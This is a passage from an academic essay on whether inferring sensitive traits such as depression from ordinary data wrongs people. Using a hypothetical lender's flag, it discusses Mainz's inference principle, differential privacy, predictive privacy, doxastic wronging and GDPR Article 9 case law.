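Smith and Jones each supplied one of the facts used to make the inference about them. Mainz considers a second objection, which concerns people who supplied no such facts. In one such case, you have no Facebook account and keep your politics private, but your friends post about theirs. Facebook knows who your friends are, and that friends tend to vote alike, so it infers how you vote.

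Mainz replies that people make such inferences all the time. If a woman keeps quiet about politics while all her friends loudly support one party, her acquaintances will guess that she supports it too, and nobody thinks they have violated her rights. He sees no difference in principle when Facebook does the same to many more people, or sometimes more accurately. If Facebook does something wrong, it may be in how it uses the inference, for example to manipulate voters.

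Mainz has a fallback if this doesn't persuade. Facebook has asked its users to import their phone contacts, and the people in those contact lists never agreed to it. If Facebook learned who your friends are this way, it may have obtained the information illegitimately, in which case the principle doesn't apply. Mainz takes no position on whether inferences from illegitimately obtained information violate privacy. He concedes that companies and governments got much of the information behind their inferences illegitimately. A company that wants to rely on the principle would first have to show where its data came from.

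The condition causes a deeper problem, because whether someone obtained information legitimately may depend on what the information reveals. In a footnote, Mainz considers a version of the dialysis case in which Tom asks about Smith's treatment because he knows what the answer will reveal. Tom also knows that Smith doesn't realise this and would rather Tom didn't find out. Mainz suggests that Tom might then have obtained the information by deception, so the principle would not cover his inference.

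Suppose two lenders collect the same spending records, and both say they want to check what applicants can afford. The first has no other purpose at the time, but buys the depression software a year later. The second already plans to screen the records for depression and doesn't mention it. Both end up with the same flags in fields nobody reads. Going by the footnote, the first lender's inference is legitimate and the second's may not be. That may well be right, since deceiving people is wrong. But the second lender's request was deceptive only because of what the records could show about people's health.

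Mainz goes further in another footnote. On some theories of the right to privacy, obtaining information is illegitimate because of the effects of someone's having it, or having what can be inferred from it. One such effect is that people lose control over how they present themselves. On such a theory, the lender might not be entitled to collect the records without further permission, because they reveal depression. An opponent of inference could then accept the Inference Principle and still object to nearly every inference that worries her.

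A defender could insist that only the manner of collection counts, such as whether the applicant freely handed over her records. The principle would then rule something out, but the defender would have to explain why her consent is enough when she has no idea what the records show. A consent requirement can also be too strict. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, describe a presumption that AI can infer "everything from everything". If that were true, and people had to accept everything their data could reveal before anyone could legitimately obtain it, almost nobody could legitimately obtain any data.

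### Differential privacy

Computer scientists reached a similar view of inference while working on a different problem, how to publish statistics about a group without exposing its members. Publishing only totals often fails to protect them. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, give the example of Mr. X, who is known to be in a medical database. Someone asks how many people in the database have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X have it. Subtracting the second answer from the first shows whether Mr. X has the trait.

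Differential privacy prevents this by requiring that the published results hardly depend on any one person's record. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, gives the formal definition. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them contains one extra person. Let K be a procedure, with some randomness in it, that turns a dataset into a published output. K is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible outputs,

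Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S]

If ε is 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105. Suppose an analysis without your record has a 10% chance of producing a result that would lead an insurer to refuse you cover. With your record included, the chance is at most about 11.05%. The formula also holds with the two datasets swapped, so the chance is at least about 9.05%.

A simple way to meet the definition for a count is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, a curve with a sharp peak at zero that falls away evenly on both sides. If the curve falls by a factor of e^0.1 with each step of 1 away from the peak, adding one person to the count changes the chance of publishing any particular number by at most that factor. The published counts are off by 10 on average, which hardly matters for a city but makes the count useless for a clinic with 20 patients. The noise also defeats the trick with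 Mr. X, because his presence changes the true count by at most one.

A smaller ε gives more privacy but less accurate results. Dwork calls the choice of ε a social question, and in practice people often choose large values. In his 2024 talk *Five stages of accepting provably robust anonymization*, Desfontaines grants that some projects can't get useful results without an ε of 10 or even 30. He also accepts that such a loose limit is hard to interpret, since at an ε of 10 the factor e^ε is about 22,000.

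### The smoker who took no part

Dwork uses the story of Mary, a smoker, to explain what the definition leaves out. Researchers analyse a dataset and learn that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurance premiums go up. Dwork accepts that the finding harms her, though it also helps her, because she joins a programme to give up smoking. But her premiums would have gone up whether or not her record was in the dataset. Dwork and Roth acknowledge that people know more about such a smoker after the study than before it. But they say his information has not leaked, because the study affects him in the same way whether or not he took part.

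*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) describes a problem with defining a loss of privacy by comparing what others know about a person before and after a publication. Under that definition, any general discovery would count as a privacy violation, including the discovery that smoking causes cancer.

Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021) apply the argument to a sensitive attribute in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*. They were responding to a paper by Kenny and colleagues about the US Census Bureau's plan to use differential privacy for the 2020 census. Kenny and colleagues had predicted the race or ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and where they lived. Their predictions were as accurate with the differentially private data as with the 2010 census data, which they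 took as a sign that the new method might not protect everyone's privacy. Bun and colleagues reply that the method worked as intended, preserving a general pattern linking names, places and ethnicity, and that to call this a violation would be "to define science to be a privacy attack".

This argument is convincing about learning the pattern. Bun and colleagues also defend applying the pattern to a particular voter, arguing that the prediction is about a relationship in the population, not about her. They point out that the prediction would change if she moved across the country or changed her name. That seems a poor reason, since it shows that the prediction depends on facts about her.

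The lender also has to take both steps. None of its 100 applicants with depression has mentioned it, so the lender must have learned the pattern from other people, perhaps volunteers in a medical study. If the researchers published the pattern with an ε of 0.1, they protected the volunteers well. The applicants were not in the study, so publishing the pattern did not expose their records.

But the lender then runs each applicant's own spending through the software. A flagged applicant's name appears on the lender's list if her row is in the data, and can't appear if it isn't. Removing that one row changes the chance of her name appearing from one to zero, which no value of ε allows. As Dwork notes, an output that is impossible on one dataset must also be impossible on its neighbours, which rules out viewing the raw data directly. The lender's list is therefore not differentially private,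 so the lender can't use differential privacy to defend the flag. Failing the definition doesn't make the list a violation, since the definition is meant for released statistics and the lender is looking at its own files. The smoking example assumes that the insurer knows Mary smokes. The Inference Principle tries to answer questions like whether the insurer may combine that fact with the study.

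### Models built from other people's data

Mühlhoff's *Predictive privacy* (2023) concerns people in the applicants' position. Even if only a small share of Facebook's more than two billion users state their sexual orientation on their profiles, Facebook has several million examples from which to learn how "likes" vary with orientation. It can then estimate the orientation of everyone else, including people who deliberately left that field blank. The examples don't need names attached, so anonymizing them may protect the people who supplied them, but it doesn't protect the people whose orientation Facebook estimates.

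Mühlhoff says that predicting personal information about someone without her knowledge or against her will violates her predictive privacy if the prediction could lead to unequal treatment. The prediction doesn't have to be accurate, so the definition covers the 90 applicants who don't have depression as well as the 60 who do.

The definition also covers some unused inferences, because it only requires that unequal treatment be possible. A new manager could start reading the lender's flags, so the lender has probably already violated the applicants' predictive privacy. If the software had deleted each flag before anyone could see it, the lender probably would not have violated it. On this definition, the objection to an unused inference is that someone might use it. The shorter definition in Mühlhoff's abstract omits the condition about unequal treatment, so even a deleted flag might count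 as a violation.

Mühlhoff also objects to applying findings about a population to one person. A study can show that smokers get cancer more often than other people. Anyone who concludes from this that Alice, who smokes, is more likely to get cancer crosses what he calls the "prediction gap" and bets on a single case. But Alice's doctor makes the same bet when advising her to quit smoking, and it would be strange to call that an invasion of her privacy. The gap is a good reason not to treat a prediction as a fact about someone, but it doesn't show that making the prediction wrongs them.

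The two sides agree more than they seem to about what differential privacy protects. Mühlhoff lists it as a protection against re-identification, not against prediction. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes it as a way to quantify the risk to individuals when their information appears in a dataset. Bell, Johnston and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adversarial Privacy*, say that it cannot protect individuals when knowledge learned from a population is used against them. Differential privacy measures how much a person exposes herself by letting others include her data. Mühlhoff asks what others can work out about her whether or not her data is included, so she can be very exposed in his sense while having risked nothing in Dwork's.

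Mühlhoff's second definition treats predictive privacy as something that protects a whole community against large data processors. He objects to the power a few companies have because they can estimate sensitive things about nearly everyone at once. Mainz, by contrast, sees nothing unjust in one party knowing far more about you than another does. That is plausible for acquaintances but less so for a company with two billion users, although the main reason to worry about the company is what it could do with its estimates.

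Mühlhoff thinks that a user who consents to data collection is in effect deciding for many others, and he wants people to recognise that their data can harm others. Munch and Mainz deny that people generally wrong anyone by sharing information about themselves, because they usually can't tell what others will infer from it. They imagine Miles, who is worried about his brother's odd behaviour and describes it to a friend, taking care not to mention his brother's health. The friend has read a lot of medical papers and works out what is wrong. It would be unfair to say that Miles did wrong.

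The mathematics of differential privacy gives another reason not to blame individuals. If a company trains its model with an ε of 0.1, one person's refusal to take part barely changes the model, so it protects nobody else. A large group's refusal might, because each person who leaves multiplies the limit on how much the probability of getting any particular model can change. For 100 people that limit is a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, which is too loose to guarantee that the model will stay much the same. This fits Mühlhoff's view that individual consent can't solve the problem, and that the law should restrict who may build such models as well as how they use them.

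## Whether a belief or a score can wrong the person it is about

Mainz defends inference partly by appealing to the common view that a thought can't violate anyone's rights. Some philosophers now think a person can wrong someone just by believing something about her, even if he never acts on the belief or mentions it. If they are right, an officer who reads the lender's flag and concludes that an applicant is depressed might wrong her without doing anything else. The software might wrong her too, if a score is enough like a belief.

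Basu and Schroeder (2018), in *Doxastic Wronging*, defend the idea that a belief can wrong the person it is about. A doxastic wrong, as they define it, is done to a particular person, who may be due an apology. The belief itself wrongs her because of its content, apart from anything the believer does before or after forming it.

In Basu and Schroeder's main example, you have struggled with alcohol for years and have now been sober for eight months. At a department reception you drink nothing, but a visiting speaker spills wine on your sleeve. When you get home your spouse smells it, and you can see from her eyes that she thinks you are drinking again. Basu and Schroeder expect you to feel that she owes you an apology. You would hardly be satisfied if she apologised for not checking first but went on believing it, or if she apologised only for letting it show. They conclude that you want her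 to apologise for the belief.

The other standard example comes from the historian John Hope Franklin, one of the few black members of a club whose staff were mostly black. A woman there took him for an attendant and expected him to get her coat. Enoch and Spectre use a similar case in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*. You are the only non-white guest at a party where nearly all the waiters are non-white, and another guest asks you for a drink. Asking is an act, but many people would also object to a guest who assumed you were a waiter and said nothing.

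### Moral stakes and evidence

Your spouse has some evidence for her belief, so it is puzzling how the belief could wrong you. People don't usually wrong others when they have adequate justification for what they do. If a friend misses lunch with you because his father is dying, he may apologize, but he hasn't wronged you. Likewise, a belief that the evidence justifies doesn't seem to wrong anyone.

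Basu and Schroeder's solution is moral encroachment, the view that moral considerations help determine whether a belief is justified. In its usual form, the view holds that a belief needs more evidence when more is at stake morally. In *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, Basu (2021) traces the idea to the philosopher Richard Rudner, who noted that we demand stronger evidence that a drug is safe than that a machine for stamping belt buckles works. Similarly, your spouse would need stronger evidence to conclude that you are drinking again than that you are biting your nails again.

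Schroeder adds that there can be good reasons to hold off from a belief that aren't evidence against it. One is that more evidence will arrive soon. He and Basu think the importance of your marriage can be another. If your spouse makes up her mind anyway, her belief wrongs you and is also unjustified, so morality never requires her to ignore good evidence.

In her later paper, Basu accepts that even a well-supported belief can wrong someone. A person who has met the raised standard of evidence is then "epistemically, but not morally, off the hook". Basu compares her to scientists who test a drug as carefully as they can and approve it, only for it to kill people. She also takes an example from the philosopher Hilde Lindemann, in which a doctor calls a patient "a plant" and tells a medical student to keep her watered. The patient probably can't understand him, but Basu thinks he wrongs her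 by thinking of her that way.

In *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk*, Babic and Johnson King (2019) discuss what they call pernicious predictive inferences, in which someone infers that a person probably has a socially disvalued trait because it is common in a group she belongs to. Some philosophers think that morality forbids such inferences even when the evidence requires them. Others reply that the evidence sometimes doesn't justify them either. The first view is bolder, but it is more useful to anyone who objects to accurate predictions, because the evidence for those predictions may be very strong.

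### The credence objection

Enoch and Spectre reject both versions. They argue against the more cautious one by changing a detail of the wine case. Suppose your spouse never quite comes to believe you are drinking again, but her credence rises from 0.1 before the reception to 0.8 when she smells the wine. You would probably be a little less hurt, but your complaint would be the same, and you might still want an apology.

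Moral encroachment doesn't explain this complaint, because it raises the amount of evidence needed for outright belief, and your spouse has no outright belief. A reason for her to put off making up her mind also isn't a reason to keep her credence at 0.1 after smelling the wine. Enoch and Spectre add two similar cases. In one, she believes only that you are *probably* drinking again. In the other, she thinks it over and can't decide, although you wanted her to believe you were sober. The complaint seems to be the same in every case, so they want one explanation for all of them. An explanation that works only for outright belief is therefore probably wrong even about outright belief.

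Some arithmetic shows why the case is awkward. Suppose people come home smelling of wine 72% of the time if they have been drinking and 2% of the time if they are sober. The smell is then 36 times as likely if you have been drinking, so by Bayes' rule your spouse's credence that you have been drinking should rise from 0.1 to 0.8. If it does, she has read the evidence correctly, and you could only ask her to read it less accurately. If spills are common and sober guests smell of wine 10% of the time, her credence should rise only to about 0.44. A credence of 0.8 would then be too high, but we can explain that mistake without mentioning morality.

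A defender could say that the evidence leaves the believer some choice. Basu (2018), in *Can Beliefs Wrong?*, describes a proposal by Sarah Paul and Jennifer Morton that several policies for responding to evidence can be equally rational, and that a relationship can determine which one a person should use. Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025), in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, also let practical factors shift a threshold for belief without accepting encroachment. Enoch and Spectre admit that their objection doesn't directly refute Paul and Morton. But they find it implausible that rationality would allow your spouse either to stay near 0.1 or to go up to 0.8 on the same evidence, as it would have to for the proposal to cover the case.

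The bolder view can account for credences, since it allows that a well-supported state of mind can wrong someone. Enoch and Spectre think it has worse problems. A person who followed it would have to think something like "the evidence clearly shows that my friend did it, but I refuse to believe so on moral grounds", which is barely coherent. The view might also imply that people shouldn't believe it. The philosopher Jennifer Saul has warned that setting morality against the evidence helps those who say that anti-racists can't face facts. If she is right, there is a moral reason not to believe the view, and by the view's own standards that could be reason enough. Enoch and Spectre don't regard either problem as conclusive.

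They still have to explain why the original cases seem so convincing. The other guest may know that nearly all the non-white people at the party are waiters, but concluding that you in particular are probably a waiter assumes that you are typical of the group, which the guest has no good reason to think. So the inference is usually poor by ordinary standards, and racist attitudes often explain why someone makes it so readily. The guest may also have owed it to you to look more carefully first.

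Your spouse may likewise owe you a hearing. Beyond that, Enoch and Spectre think you really want her to look hard at the evidence and see that you are sober. Since the evidence points the other way, this amounts to wishing the evidence were different. They compare it to wanting someone to find you attractive, which can matter enormously to you even though the other person does nothing wrong by not being attracted. They concede that the comparison is imperfect, because we expect people to apologize for beliefs but not for a lack of attraction.

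These explanations are fairly convincing about the party but less so about the marriage, where even Enoch and Spectre call their conclusion counterintuitive. Enoch and Spectre also accept that a belief can harm the person it is about, and that we can say the belief wrongs her as shorthand for something wrong in how the believer reached it.

### Believing people and predicting them

*How Can Beliefs Wrong?* (Marušić and White, 2018) gives the best answer to the credence objection, and it doesn't rely on a threshold for belief. It starts from the philosopher P. F. Strawson's distinction between two stances towards people. In the participant stance, we reason with people, trust them, and resent it if they let us down, while in the objective stance we treat them as things to be managed or predicted. Marušić and White think that beliefs, like actions, are ways of relating to people, and that a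 belief wrongs someone if it falls short of the regard she can legitimately expect.

Suppose your partner has betrayed your trust and promises not to do it again. You could take them at their word, or you could consider what sort of person they are and conclude that there is a 60% chance they will keep the promise. In the second case you neither believe nor distrust them, because you have treated them only as a source of evidence. If your spouse does the same when she smells the wine, it matters little whether she ends up with a belief or a credence of 0.8.

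Enoch and Spectre reply that in many of the cases nobody has made a claim for anyone to believe. Marušić and White also limit their own claim, using the example of Alfred, who concludes that Betty's Rolex is a fake because he looks down on people like her. His contempt is wrong, but they doubt that his belief about the watch wrongs her.

Crawford, in *Wronging in Believing*, doubts that the objective stance explains the club case. Agnes, a white member, predicts from John's race that he is an attendant, but she would still resent him if he were rude to her, so she hasn't stopped regarding him as a person. Agnes seems to wrong John, but the content of her belief can't be the reason, because Bert believes the same thing and doesn't seem to wrong him. Bert has never been to such a club, and he concludes that John is an attendant because John is wearing a tuxedo and Bert thinks only attendants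 wear them.

Crawford thinks the difference lies in the principles behind their inferences. On this view, a belief wrongs someone if the inference behind it follows a principle that people in her position have sufficiently weighty objections to. This extends T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which Healey uses to explain why it is wrong to nap in a stranger's bed. Black members of the club could object to a principle that lets people infer someone's job from his race, because it would deprive them of recognition and opportunities. Without that principle, Agnes would only have to make the small effort of looking for a uniform. Crawford finds the wine case harder. A spouse who has lived through earlier relapses may need to notice the signs early to help, so she has weighty objections to a principle that forbids her to infer a relapse.

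### Whether a score is like a belief

The lender's score of 0.4 is more like your spouse's credence than like a belief. If people can reasonably complain about credences, they may also be able to complain about scores, but moral encroachment in its usual form explains neither complaint. It applies more easily if the lender turns the score into the label "depressed".

Ma and Valton (2023), in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, argue that software might commit doxastic wrongs, which means wronging people by what it believes about them. They define belief mostly by its function, so an agent believes something if it tends to reason and act as though it were true. They count a system's predictions, such as "there is a 75% chance that this patient has the condition", as its beliefs. They also say little would change if we called these "belief-like states" instead.

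Ma and Valton's main example is COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It gave a risk score of 8 to Brisha Borden, a black woman with four juvenile misdemeanours, and a score of 3 to Vernon Prater, a white man whose record included two armed robberies. Ma and Valton agree that a judge who gave Borden a longer sentence because of the score would wrong her, but they disagree about the score alone. One finds it very intuitive that the score wronged her, while the other doesn't find this intuitive if nobody acts on the score or tells her about it. They add that most arguments for doxastic wronging rest on intuitions of this kind.

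Their definition of belief also fits unused inferences badly. The lender's approval rule never uses the flag, so the system isn't disposed to treat the applicant as depressed in any way. By that definition, the flag doesn't seem to be a belief. It would become more like one if the lender connected it to the approval rule, but then it would no longer be unused.

Another difficulty is that you can expect trust from your spouse, but the applicant has no such history with the software. Because the software can't take her at her word, it can't refuse to either. The lender does deal with her, and it might owe her something if she had told it she was well and it trusted the software instead, but the applicants in the example have said nothing about their health. Marušić and White also accept that the objective stance is sometimes fine, and a lender working out whether someone can repay a loan is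 a plausible case.

Ma and Valton suggest that moral stakes could affect scores too. A system might need more tests before reporting a 75% chance of cancer than before reporting a 75% chance of flu. That is sensible for a patient who wants a diagnosis, but it would be an odd remedy for a loan applicant who wants to keep her health private, because the lender would have to collect more information about her health.

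Crawford's approach is easier to apply to software, since a program does apply a general rule to everyone. We can ask whether people who have depression, or who might be wrongly thought to have it, have weighty objections to letting lenders infer depression from spending. They probably do, but their weightiest objections are to what lenders would do with the inferences. The objection that such inferences are disrespectful doesn't depend on their use, but it is harder to assess.

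### The model, the lender and the officer

If the flag wrongs the applicant, the model itself is probably not to blame. Basu and Schroeder discuss the objection that people control their beliefs no more than a tornado controls its path, and that a tornado wrongs nobody. They think the comparison fails because people can respond to reasons. It fits the lender's software much better, which can't reconsider an output on the grounds that it would be unfair to someone. Ma and Valton suspect that whether a system can wrong people depends on what kind of agency it has. They think that, for now, responsibility generally lies with the people who design or deploy the system, though this could change as systems become better able to control their own states.

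Buying the software and running it on applicants are acts, so if the lender wrongs anyone by doing them, the wrong isn't doxastic in Basu and Schroeder's sense. It is closer to the wrong Munch describes when he says that an inquiry can violate someone's privacy even if the inquirer learns nothing. Someone who objects to a flag that no person has read therefore has a stronger argument if it is about inquiry rather than belief.

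The original thesis applies directly to an officer who reads the flag, because he can have beliefs about the applicant. If he understands that 0.4 means she probably isn't depressed, he only becomes more confident than before that she is, and the credence objection applies. If he takes the flag as a diagnosis, he has made a mistake, and we don't need moral stakes to explain why his belief is unjustified. Moral encroachment would make a difference with a score of perhaps 0.9, which might be enough to justify a belief about something trivial but not one about someone's mental illness.

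### False and true inferences

The thesis is most plausible for false beliefs. In both of the main examples the believer is mistaken, and Schroeder holds that a belief wrongs someone only when it falsely diminishes them. Crawford explains this as making the person's own contribution to the world out to be smaller or worse than it is. Suppose an officer sees that a flagged applicant hardly ever goes out and puts this down to depression, when she is saving for a house. He has mistaken her decision for a symptom, which might well count as falsely diminishing her. But the score alone describes the group, so it isn't false even for the 90 who are well, and on Schroeder's view it would be hard to say that it wrongs them.

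The analogy with the wine case mostly fails for the 60 flagged applicants who do have depression. If you had been drinking, your spouse would hardly owe you an apology for believing it, and Enoch and Spectre doubt that people have the same intuitions when the suspicion is true. But a true belief can still come from a bad inference. Basu thinks that if Franklin had been an attendant, it would still have been racist not to consider that he might be a member.

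Basu also suggests, tentatively, that a true belief can be morally wrong because it invades someone's privacy. Her example is doxing, which means publishing someone's personal details online, often to intimidate them. A person who searches for the victim's name may learn those details without having helped to publish them, and Basu thinks that this person runs a moral risk by being right. Thomson would disagree, since she holds that merely knowing something about a person can't violate their right to privacy. Even if Basu is right, the applicants with depression would have a different objection from those without it, who would object to being misjudged rather than found out.

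## How data-protection law treats inferred traits

Philosophers disagree about whether the lender's flag wrongs anyone, but European law can forbid it either way. The GDPR applies to the processing of personal data, which means any operation performed on the data, including recording, storing and consulting it. A lender therefore processes an applicant's data when it computes a score from her spending and when it stores the result in a field that nobody opens, even if no decision follows.

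Two general rules already create problems for the lender, whatever trait it infers. Under Article 6, a controller needs a legal ground for processing, such as consent, a contract, or a legitimate interest that the person's own interests don't outweigh. Under Article 5, personal data must be "limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. The lender doesn't use the flag to approve loans, so it would have to name some other purpose and show that the flag serves it. The fact that nobody uses the flag is the lender's best defence in the philosophical debate, but it counts against the lender under Article 5, because it is hard to argue that unused data are necessary.

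### Articles 9 and 22

Article 9 is stricter. It forbids processing personal data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also forbids processing genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Lawyers call these special category data.

Health data include information about a person's past, current or future health. One of the GDPR's recitals, the explanatory passages that precede its articles, gives "disease risk" as an example and adds that the source of the information doesn't matter. A 40% chance of having depression seems to count as health data. A 5% chance may count too, in which case the lender holds health data about all 1,000 applicants, including the 850 it didn't flag.

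Article 9 has ten exceptions, including explicit consent, medical care, scientific research and reasons of substantial public interest set out in law. They do not include contracts or legitimate interests, which businesses rely on for much of their ordinary processing. The lender would probably need explicit consent to look for depression, and applicants who have kept quiet about an illness are unlikely to give it.

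Another exception covers data that a person has "manifestly made public". The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, read it narrowly in *Schrems v Meta* (2024). Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had said at a public panel discussion that he is gay. The Court held that his remark did not entitle Meta, Facebook's owner, to process other data about his sexual orientation, gathered from other companies' websites and apps, to target advertising at him.

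Article 22, by contrast, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR gives the example of software that refuses an online credit application. Such decisions are lawful if a contract requires them, legislation authorises them or the person explicitly consents, and the person can usually insist that a human review the result. Since the lender's flag plays no part in any decision, Article 22 does not protect the applicants it describes.

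However, a score can itself be a decision. In a 2023 case, the German credit agency SCHUFA had calculated how likely a woman was to repay a loan and sent the score to a bank, which turned her down. SCHUFA said that the bank had made the decision, but the Court held that producing such a score is already an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. The same calculation can therefore fall inside or outside Article 22 depending on how someone else uses it. The lender's flag falls outside even on this broad reading, because nobody uses it.

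### Whether a conclusion about someone is personal data

These rules apply only if the inference is personal data, which the GDPR defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Two judgments under the GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 directive that defined personal data in much the same way, dealt with conclusions one person had reached about another.

In *YS and Others* (2014), people who had applied for residence permits in the Netherlands asked to see the minute, an internal document in which a case officer sets out the applicant's details and explains how the law applies to them. The Court held that the details were personal data but the legal analysis was not, since it was at most information about how the authority had applied the law. The right of access lets people check that their data are accurate and lawfully processed, and the Court did not think it was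 meant to give them the authority's legal reasoning. If the Court had applied this to all reasoning about people, the lender could have called the flag its own analysis and kept it from the applicants.

*Nowak* (2017) made it much harder to argue that inferences about a person aren't personal data. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an exam and asked for his marked script. The Irish data-protection authority rejected his complaint because it didn't consider exam scripts personal data. The EU's Court of Justice disagreed, holding that personal data include opinions and assessments as well as facts, provided they relate to the person through their content, purpose or effect. The examiner's comments were an opinion about Nowak's performance, so they were personal data of both Nowak and the examiner.

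A score for depression is an assessment of the applicant in the same sense. But *Nowak* didn't overrule *YS*, so it is less clear how much of the reasoning behind that score she could demand to see.

The Court also limited what Nowak could correct. A candidate can't use the right to rectification to improve his answers after the exam, and an examiner's comment may be inaccurate if it doesn't record what the examiner thought of the answers. The 90 applicants who are flagged but aren't depressed could therefore have the word "depressed" corrected, but to correct a score of 0.4 they may have to show that the software miscalculated it.

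### Ordinary data that reveal a trait

Article 9 covers data that reveal a trait, and since 2022 the Court has read this very broadly. In *OT* (2022), Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online, including the name of each person's spouse or partner. The Court held that the name was special category data because readers can often work out a person's sexual orientation from it, even though it isn't stated. The test is met if someone could infer the trait through what the law firm Baker McKenzie summarises as "an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction", even if nobody has done so.

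The German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had ordered Meta to stop combining Facebook accounts with records of users' visits to other websites and apps unless the users consented. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court held that such records fall under Article 9 if they reveal a listed trait, as visits to a health-related or religious website might. It added that this applies even if the company did not want to learn the trait or the information is incorrect. If a company collects data in bulk without separating them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban.

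*Lindenapotheke* (2024) was about a German pharmacist who sold medicines through Amazon. A competitor sued, arguing that the pharmacist needed the customers' consent to process their names, addresses and orders. The medicines required no prescription, and any customer might have been buying for someone else. The Court still classed the orders as health data, because it was reasonably probable that the customers would take the medicines themselves. It also considered the seriousness of any illness irrelevant.

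Neither the controller's intention nor the accuracy of the inference matters under Article 9. This avoids two difficulties in the philosophical accounts. Munch had to widen his account of inquiry to cover people who invade someone's privacy by accident, whereas Article 9 already covers accidental inferences. Hernández thinks that people lose no privacy when others believe something false about them, but Article 9 protects both the 90 applicants who are well and the 60 who are depressed. Article 5 of the GDPR does require personal data to be accurate, so a lender that labels a healthy applicant "depressed" may break both articles.

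The test may also cover too much. The applicants' spending records make it possible to infer depression, so the records might have been health data before the lender ran any software. In that case Article 9 would apply to the lender from the day it received the records, and the inference would only make things worse. Hannah Ruschemeier, who opposes weakening Article 9, accepts in Verfassungsblog's *The Omnibus Package of the EU Commission* (2025) that the rule is difficult to apply, because AI can make almost any data revealing. She thinks it unhelpful to treat a food delivery to a psychiatric hospital the same way as the extensive health profiles that Meta and Google build.

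### Doping bans and health data

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Case C-474/24* (2026), usually known as *NADA Austria*, limits the test. Austrian law requires the national anti-doping agency to publish the names of athletes who break the rules, along with their sport, the rule they broke and the length of the ban. Four athletes wanted their names and sports removed from the websites or kept off them, arguing, among other things, that the information was special category data. A separate anti-doping committee, unlike the agency, had named the banned substance in its press releases.

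In its judgment of 14 July 2026, the Court repeated the broad test from *Lindenapotheke* and found that a ban alone does not meet it. If the notice doesn't mention a substance or method, nothing in it connects the offence to the athlete's health. Naming the substance generally isn't enough either, but the name could reveal something about an athlete's health when combined with other information. The Court's example is an athlete who takes a banned substance for a medical condition without having applied for permission to use it as treatment. The Court left the Austrian court to decide whether these press releases contained health data. Even if they did, publishing them could be lawful for reasons of substantial public interest.

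After this judgment, a remote possibility of inferring something about a person's health is unlikely to be enough. It must be possible to infer the trait from the data, perhaps with the help of other information. The Court didn't say how probable the conclusion must be or who must hold the other information, and both would matter to the lender. Its software can infer depression from spending, but only with a probability of 40%. A furniture shop that holds similar records but has no such software could argue that its records reveal nothing. The lender's stored flag is an easier case than either set of records because it explicitly concerns the applicant's mental health.

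The Court also held that publishing a ban seriously interferes with the athlete's rights even if it reveals nothing about health, because anyone can read the publication and it invites social disapproval. A flag that nobody reads is not public and invites no disapproval. The GDPR's stated reason for protecting special category data is that processing them could create significant risks to people's rights, which is compatible with thinking that an unused inference has harmed nobody so far. In a case about Austrian Post's guesses at people's party preferences, the Court held that breaking the GDPR does not automatically entitle anyone to compensation.

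### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, nearly proposed to undo this line of cases. The change appeared in a leaked internal draft of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify the EU's data rules. The Austrian privacy group noyb, which Schrems founded, set out the draft's changes in *Text of the internal draft amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy*. Under the draft, Article 9 would have covered most traits only where the data "directly reveals" them about a specific person. Genetic and biometric data would have kept their stricter protection.

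The draft's recital said that special protection is proportionate only where processing could create significant risks. It said most traits pose no such risk if someone can infer them only by "comparison, cross-referencing, collation or deduction", or if the information doesn't concern a specific person "with certainty". As noyb points out, the first condition uses the Court's wording in *OT* to opposite effect. The second would probably have excluded nearly every statistical prediction from special protection, including the lender's 0.4, though Articles 5 and 6 would still have applied.

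The draft has some merit. Even noyb finds it understandable that companies struggle to separate sensitive data from the rest, and a rule that covers almost everything is hard to obey. But the draft's distinction between disclosed and inferred traits is odd, because people who hide a trait usually have more reason to want it protected. A woman who posts that she has cancer would have kept the protection of Article 9, while a woman who told nobody would have lost it if a company inferred her illness. Ruschemeier adds that the largest platforms would have gained most, because they can infer sensitive traits without asking for them.

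The draft was less clear about how to treat an inference once a company had recorded it. A database entry that reads "depressed" looks like data that directly reveal a trait, even if the company inferred it. But noyb notes that advertising systems often work with correlations alone, and can show a woman advertisements for nappies without recording her as pregnant. The draft might therefore have encouraged companies to act on their inferences without recording them.

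The Commission removed the change before publishing its proposal later that month. Newman (2025), in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*, reports that Anu Talus, chair of the European Data Protection Board, was "quite relieved". But the digital-rights network EDRi (2026) argued that the published proposal would still weaken protection for inferred sensitive data, because a new exception would let AI systems retain such data if removing it took disproportionate effort. EDRi also objected to changes that would make automated decisions easier to justify under Article 22.

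The proposal then went to the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments. The Council's first compromise text dropped the changes to Article 22 and to the definition of personal data, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council's later compromise text from May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), kept the exception for AI but restricted it to sensitive data that end up in a model or its training data incidentally. The exception would not cover sensitive data that users type into an AI system, or processing whose purpose requires such data. The lender's software wouldn't qualify, because its purpose is to find depression.

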